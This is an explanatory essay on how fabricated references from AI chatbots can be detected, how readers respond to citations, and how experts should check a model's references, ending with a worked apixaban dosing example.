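In 2024, Agrawal and colleagues tested questioning a model about its own references, in a study that Rao and colleagues summarise. In one version, they asked the model directly whether a paper existed. In another, they asked it several times who wrote the paper and compared the replies. Models often gave different authors each time for an invented paper, but gave the correct authors for many real ones.

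This is a form of repetition filter that needs only one title to start with. But it can reject genuine papers, because models often get a title right but its authors wrong. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the Qwen model gave the right title in 40% of references but the right authors in only 13%.

More recently, researchers have looked for signs of fabrication in a model's internal activity. Naboulsi's probe, trained on references, separated real from fabricated ones with an AUC of 0.89, much better than answer correctness did in the orthopaedic study. To check whether the probe was merely detecting difficult questions, Naboulsi tested a second probe, trained to predict difficulty, on the same references. It scored only 0.52. The difficulty measure was crude, based on how often the base model gave any citation in four attempts.

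The probe may still have relied on wording, because it used the model's internal activity while the model processed the reference's text. Naser's classifier, which used only the text, scored almost as well on a different set of references. Training a text-only classifier on Naboulsi's references would show how much the internal activity adds.

Internal signals are also hard to use. Naboulsi needed 2,294 references already labelled real or fabricated to train the probe. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that each part of a reference needs its own probe, and that the best layer to probe also varies. In the Qwen model's 64 processing layers, wrong authors were easiest to detect at layer 46 and wrong years at layer 2. Above all, a probe needs access to the model's internal activity, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

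### Asking a model to judge

Xu and colleagues also gave their 13 models 100 references from published papers, half of them invalid, and asked whether each was valid. The models could search the web, but their average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Baidu's ERNIE scored highest, at 56%, because it called 94 of the 100 references invalid. It caught all 50 invalid references but also rejected 44 of the 50 valid ones.

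Models that were only guessing would score about 50%, so either something pushed them towards the wrong verdict or Xu and colleagues counted unusable replies as errors. The choice of references may partly explain the low score. People had confirmed the valid ones by hand, possibly after an automatic search had failed to find them. The invalid ones had appeared in published papers, so a web search could find them in reference lists, which could make them look real.

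Newer models did much better in a different test. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) took real references, mostly to computer science papers, and changed one part of each, such as the year or an author. They compared three chatbots with two checking tools. Hallucinator looks up the title and authors in bibliographic databases. CiteTracer, which Li and colleagues built, follows any links in the reference, searches eight scholarly sources and then the web, and compares every part of the reference with what it finds.

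| Checker | Genuine references accepted | Faulty references caught |
|---|---|---|
| CiteTracer | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.6% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.5% | 46.3% |
| Hallucinator | 97.0% | 24.5% |

The models in this test were newer than those in *GHOSTCITE*, but the task was also easier in one respect. Each faulty reference was a near copy of a real one, so a checker that found the original could see the difference. An entirely invented paper has no original, so the checker has to decide whether the paper doesn't exist or the search missed it. The two sets of figures therefore don't show how much the models themselves improved.

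Hallucinator scored low because it ignores years, journals and identifiers. Only about a third of the faulty references had a wrong title or author, so it could not have caught the rest. Claude had nearly the opposite weakness, identifying 99.5% of the wrong identifiers but only 54.5% of the wrong author lists.

CiteTracer had an advantage because its own developers designed the test. They also ran CiteTracer on 957 references that conference organisers had identified as fabricated, and it flagged 97.1% of them. But a test with only fabricated references can't show how often a tool rejects genuine ones, and a checker that rejected everything, as ERNIE nearly did, would score 100%. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) tests the AtomGPT reference checker in the same way, on 100 known fabrications.

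False alarms matter most when fabrications are rare. In the test with altered references, CiteTracer labeled 3.3% of the genuine ones hallucinated. If a chatbot gives 100 references and invents 30, a tool with these error rates would flag all 30 and about two real ones, so more than 90% of its flags would be correct. Xu and colleagues found about one invalid reference in 3,000 in published papers. At that rate, the same tool would raise about 100 false alarms for each invalid reference.

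A failed search is especially hard to interpret, because the work may exist but be missing from the databases searched. The main academic indexes do not include US court decisions, for example. Naboulsi's automatic database check agreed with a person's labels for only 46% of a sample of references, partly because it could not distinguish works its databases do not cover from works that do not exist.

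### Looking up a reference

Anyone can check a reference directly by looking up its identifier, comparing the title and authors with the record, and reading the relevant passage. Each step can reveal a problem that the others don't.

Software can quickly check whether a DOI or web address opens. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests web addresses and looks up dead ones in the Wayback Machine, and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, often because websites blocked automatic visits. The results also depended on how the model used the tool. In an earlier trial, the smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected.

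A working link shows only that a page exists. The reader still has to check that the page is for the cited paper, because invented references often include another paper's identifier.

A wrong title can also make a reference to a real paper look fabricated. Xu and colleagues found a 2021 conference paper that cited "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", by Kenny and Keane, from a 2019 conference. A search for that title in Google Scholar and DBLP, a computer science index, found nothing. The paper exists, but its title begins "Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning". The reference gives the correct authors and conference.

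The table shows what each step would reveal about this reference and about four hypothetical versions of it.

| Version | Opening the identifier | Comparing title, authors and conference | Reading the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | No identifier to open | Title search fails, but authors and conference lead to the paper | Shows whether it supports the claim |
| With another paper's DOI | Opens the wrong paper | Finds the right paper | Shows whether it supports the claim |
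| With an invented co-author | Opens the right paper | Reveals the extra name | Shows whether it supports the claim |
| Correct, but cited for something it doesn't say | Opens the right paper | Everything matches | Reveals the fault |
| An invented paper by the same authors | Fails or opens another paper | Finds no such paper | Nothing to read |

When every search for a cited paper fails, the contents list of the journal issue or conference can show whether the paper was published there. One security paper cited "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" from a 2021 conference. Xu and colleagues checked the complete proceedings and confirmed that it was not there.

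An entry in Google Scholar does not prove that a reference is genuine either, because Google Scholar also lists works that it has found only in other papers' references. Xu and colleagues found one such entry for a 2018 article on detecting tampered computer chips. Several papers cited it, but the researchers could find no copy of it, and its volume and page numbers did not fit the journal.

Checking references carefully takes far more work than using any of the automatic signals. Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 references in published papers, and 16 people spent about a month checking them. They found that 1,301 were valid, 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid.

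## How should experts treat the references and reasons a model gives?

An expert needs to treat a model's answer, reasons and references as separate claims, and decide which to check based on what they will use. Checking references takes so long that a busy professional may try to judge them by the answer, or the answer by them, but neither shortcut is reliable.

### Four shortcuts

A surgeon who recognises that a chatbot's answer is right still can't assume that its reference is sound. In the orthopaedic examination, knowing that GPT-5's answer was right lowered the estimated risk of a failed reference only from 23% to 16%. In the gum disease examination, it made no clear difference. A good explanation doesn't guarantee a sound reference either, since most of the failed references given with correct orthopaedic answers came with one.

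A failed reference, one that is fake or doesn't support the answer, is a good reason to look at the answer again but not to discard it. In the orthopaedic estimate, 53% of answers with failed references were still correct.

Real references also don't guarantee that the answer is right. Even when the reference supported GPT-5's claim, the answer was correct only 86% of the time, compared with 78% for all answers. Knowing only that a reference exists probably tells the reader less than knowing that it supports the claim. Reading the source is much more useful, because an expert who finds the full answer in a reliable source no longer has to judge it by the chatbot's behaviour.

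The few studies that compared models on both answers and references disagree on whether better answers come with better references, so a hospital or law firm cannot count on a model with high examination scores to give good references. It would learn more by testing the model's references in its own field, with the search settings its staff will use.

### What an expert needs the reference for

An expert who can already judge an answer may still need a reference, for example to leave a record. If a hospital committee writes a treatment protocol, colleagues must be able to find the evidence and see whether it still applies five years later, however confident the committee was in the answer.

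A reference can also supply a detail that the expert doesn't remember. A doctor may know which drug to use but not the exact dose for a patient with weak kidneys. The doctor can confirm the choice of drug from general knowledge, but needs a dosing guide or the drug's prescribing information to confirm the dose.

A lawyer needs a reference because a precedent is part of the argument. In common-law systems, such as England and the United States, courts must follow certain earlier decisions. A lawyer can use logic to show that a rule would be sensible, but needs a statute or a judgment to show that it is law. The other side also needs to read the judgment and check whether its facts differ or a higher court has overruled it.

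### Do references make readers trust an answer?

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI search summaries for nine queries, on subjects from gun control to vaccine schedules. One group saw the summaries without references, and another saw the same text with clickable references. Participants rated their trust in each summary on a seven-point scale. References raised the average rating by 0.09 points, a small but statistically significant increase.

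Li and Aral also made second versions of seven answers, each with one bad reference. Five had a broken link and two had a link to an irrelevant page. The bad references lowered trust by only 0.02 points, which was not significant. They conclude that references increase trust even when a model has invented them. But they changed just one reference per answer, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.05 points to a rise of 0.01. A single bad reference could therefore have cancelled about half of the gain.

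In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the replies from 1 to 10. The references were web pages found by searching for the reply, but some participants got only irrelevant ones, taken at random from other participants' questions. The average rating was 7.73 with no references, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

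Relevant references raised trust by 0.39 points. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random references than with relevant ones, so random references added about 0.13. Ding and colleagues write in their abstract that trust was higher even with random references, but they did not test that 0.13 across all the answers. A rough calculation from their figures gives an interval from about −0.1 to 0.3, so the random references may have added nothing. Even this interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people.

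The two experiments show that references make the public slightly more trusting. They don't establish that useless references work as well as good ones.

The effect may also fade when readers can judge the answer for themselves. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) gave 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with or without signs of the chatbot's confidence or sources. These signs slightly changed how people saw the answers, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. An expert who can tell whether an answer is right is in a similar position, although the experiment did not test experts.

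References can help readers reject wrong answers if readers consult them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. But in a fact-checking experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not increase over-reliance. Participants could click to reveal two passages of evidence, and often used them to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. Easy access to evidence may explain the difference, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

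### Do readers check them?

Most readers don't open most references. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants could see a reference's web address by moving the mouse over its number. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had references (10%), and 58% of participants never did it. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, perhaps because doubt had made them check.

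Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, watched 12 students use nine chatbots. They asked the students to evaluate each answer's accuracy but did not mention references. ChatGPT's references attracted the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Their satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5.

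In Li and Aral's experiment, people who saw references spent six seconds longer on each answer and made about one extra click for every three answers. Six seconds is enough to glance at a page but not to find and read the relevant passage.

In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, most said they verified answers at least some of the time, mainly by searching elsewhere or looking at the sources. That could mean checking only one answer in ten. One person the researchers interviewed took a chatbot's high confidence as a sign that it had checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

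A survey of 94 researchers by Xu and colleagues suggests that many professionals do not check references carefully, even though they have more to lose from a bad one than the participants in these experiments did. Of the 30 who answered as peer reviewers, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly. Among all respondents, 39 admitted copying reference entries into their papers without checking them. People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so the true figures may be higher.

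### Fabricated references in medicine, law and research

In medicine, unchecked references have reached published papers. Topaz and colleagues audited 2.5 million biomedical papers and published the results in *The Lancet* in 2026. They flagged thousands of suspected fabricated references, according to *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, which has the same lead author. Typically, a flagged reference had a plausible title and authors, but its identifier led to an unrelated paper. In one article on urinary diversion surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

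Thousands of fabricated references in 2.5 million papers probably affect fewer than one paper in a hundred. But a single article can contain many of them, as the surgical example shows. A surgeon who relied on that article could not have traced most of its evidence, even if its advice was good.

Asking a model to recover the missing source is unlikely to help. When Topaz and colleagues gave 26 models passages that had contained fabricated references, the models' suggestions bore little resemblance to the originals. A reader who tried this could easily get another fabricated reference.

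Courts can penalise lawyers for fabricated references. Rao and colleagues note that in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer was sanctioned for a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. A good argument does not excuse a fabricated reference, because a court cannot apply a decision that no court has made. In the *Ayinde* case, the judge found the barrister's submission logical and fair, but the non-existent judgment still gave it no support. The lawyer then has to find a real authority for the point or make it without one. Legal research tools with search make real authorities easier to find, but lawyers still have to read what they find.

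Xu and colleagues cite a report by GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, of hallucinated citations in papers accepted for the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. Their own audit of NeurIPS papers from 2020 to 2025 found 391 invalid references in 308 papers, or 1.5% of the total. They could not trace 332 of these references, and the other 59 had incorrect details.

Across the eight conferences that Xu and colleagues audited, the share of papers with an invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. The timing suggests that AI tools contributed, but Xu and colleagues could not determine who or what had produced each reference.

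A paper's experiments can be sound even if one of its references is fabricated. But the fabricated reference can't support the claim it was cited for, such as who first had an idea or whether a rival method had already failed. The paper may also be withdrawn. Rao and colleagues mention one withdrawn from ICLR, another AI conference, after reviewers found AI-generated references in it.

### When another model reads the reference

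Some organisations have a second model review what the first one writes, and the second model may react to the references themselves. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine. They presented each claim both without a citation and with a real or fabricated one. Another language model, which had the correct labels, marked the responses.

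| Model | Errors on true claims, no citation | Errors on true claims, fabricated citation | Errors on false claims, no citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 43.8% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% | 21.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% | 17.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% | 11.2% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 40.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 24.1% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% | 19.4% |

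Every model made more errors on true claims when those claims came with a fabricated citation. The increase ranged from about 3 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2 to more than 20 for Llama 3.1 8B. Khurana and colleagues say that this combination produced the most errors in every model, but in their figures, Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek V3.2 made more errors on false claims with no citation.

Fabricated citations reduced errors on false claims by between 6.5 and 13.9 points for Llama, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude, but raised them by up to 4.6 points for Phi-4 Mini and the two Gemma models. The first three models apparently became more likely to reject any claim with a fabricated citation, whether it was true or false, so their fewer errors on false claims don't necessarily mean they got better at telling true claims from false ones.

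Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by as much as 15.6 points for GPT-5.4 mini. However, many of these citations were to papers on other subjects, because Khurana and colleagues deliberately took half of all citations from a different field. They had no matching papers for general knowledge, so they used details from papers in the other fields. It may have been reasonable for a model to doubt a claim about history attributed to a medical journal. The results are therefore better evidence about badly matched citations than about relevant ones.

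Invented citations had about the same effect whether they named *Nature* or an obscure journal, but their wording mattered more. Citations placed at the start, as in "According to...", were among the riskiest in most models, while those giving only a name and year usually did the least harm.

The results from Khurana and colleagues suggest that an invented reference could lead a model reviewing another model's work to reject a correct answer. To reduce this risk, the reviewing model could judge each claim without its citation, while separate software or a person looks up the reference. Khurana and colleagues did not test one model reviewing another's work, however, and most of the models they used were small.

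### When an answer is useful without a source

Many questions don't justify this effort. A researcher who asks how to rotate the labels on a chart can test the suggestion. A doctor who has forgotten what an abbreviation stands for may recognise the answer at once. In both cases, a reference would add nothing, and asking for one could introduce a fabrication into an otherwise correct reply.

Whether to check depends on how often the answer is wrong, how much harm an error would do and how many errors the check would catch. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong and checking a reference takes five minutes. If the check caught every error, it would save time on average when an error would waste more than 100 minutes (5 ÷ 0.05). But in the orthopaedic study, only half of GPT-5's wrong answers came with failed references. If the check catches half the errors, the threshold rises to 200 minutes. An awkward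 chart label takes far less time than that to fix, but a wrong drug dose can do far more harm than the loss of 200 minutes.

People also make mistakes in references. The papers from 2020 to 2022 that Xu and colleagues audited were almost all written before ChatGPT's release, yet between 0.76% and 0.98% of them each year had an invalid reference. The papers in the full audit had about 39 references each, and most of the affected papers had only one invalid reference, so roughly one reference in 4,000 was invalid.

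This human rate is an underestimate because the audit software compared only titles. It would not detect a wrong author, or a real paper that does not support the claim. Still, the rate was far higher for the five models released in 2026 that Topaz and colleagues tested, which fabricated a reference in 35% of their responses when answering from memory. The tasks differ, and human authors had time to correct their lists, but human error doesn't justify trusting a chatbot's references as much as a published reference list.

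### Checking one clinical answer

Imagine that a doctor is treating an 82-year-old woman for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. She weighs 74 kg and her kidneys work normally. The doctor asks a chatbot for her dose of apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots.

The chatbot recommends 5 mg twice a day and says that the lower 2.5 mg dose is only for patients with kidney disease. It cites "Apixaban versus Warfarin in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation", published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2011.

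The doctor should first check the dose against the drug's current prescribing information, because a wrong dose could harm the patient whatever the reference contains. The cited paper may be out of date. The US prescribing information recommends the lower dose for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: age 80 or older, weight 60 kg or less, and blood creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more, which indicates weak kidneys. This patient meets only the age condition, so 5 mg is right. The doctor should also confirm her weight and creatinine in her records and check for other medicines that interact with apixaban.

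The rule the chatbot gives as its reason is wrong, even though it produces the right dose for this patient. Another woman of the same age with healthy kidneys who weighed 58 kg would meet two of the conditions and need 2.5 mg, but the chatbot's rule would give her 5 mg. The doctor should not reuse the explanation or teach it to a trainee.

The doctor can now prescribe the drug without looking up the chatbot's reference. If the notes need a source for the dose, the prescribing information is the right one.

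The reference matters if the doctor wants to cite the trial in a hospital protocol. In that case, the doctor should look up the paper, compare its details with the chatbot's version and read the methods. This paper is real, but the trial used the same three conditions to choose the dose, which contradicts the chatbot's explanation. The trial also excluded patients with severe kidney disease, so the protocol would need other evidence for them.

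If the paper had turned out not to exist, the patient's dose would still be 5 mg. The doctor would leave the reference out of the protocol and search for a real trial.
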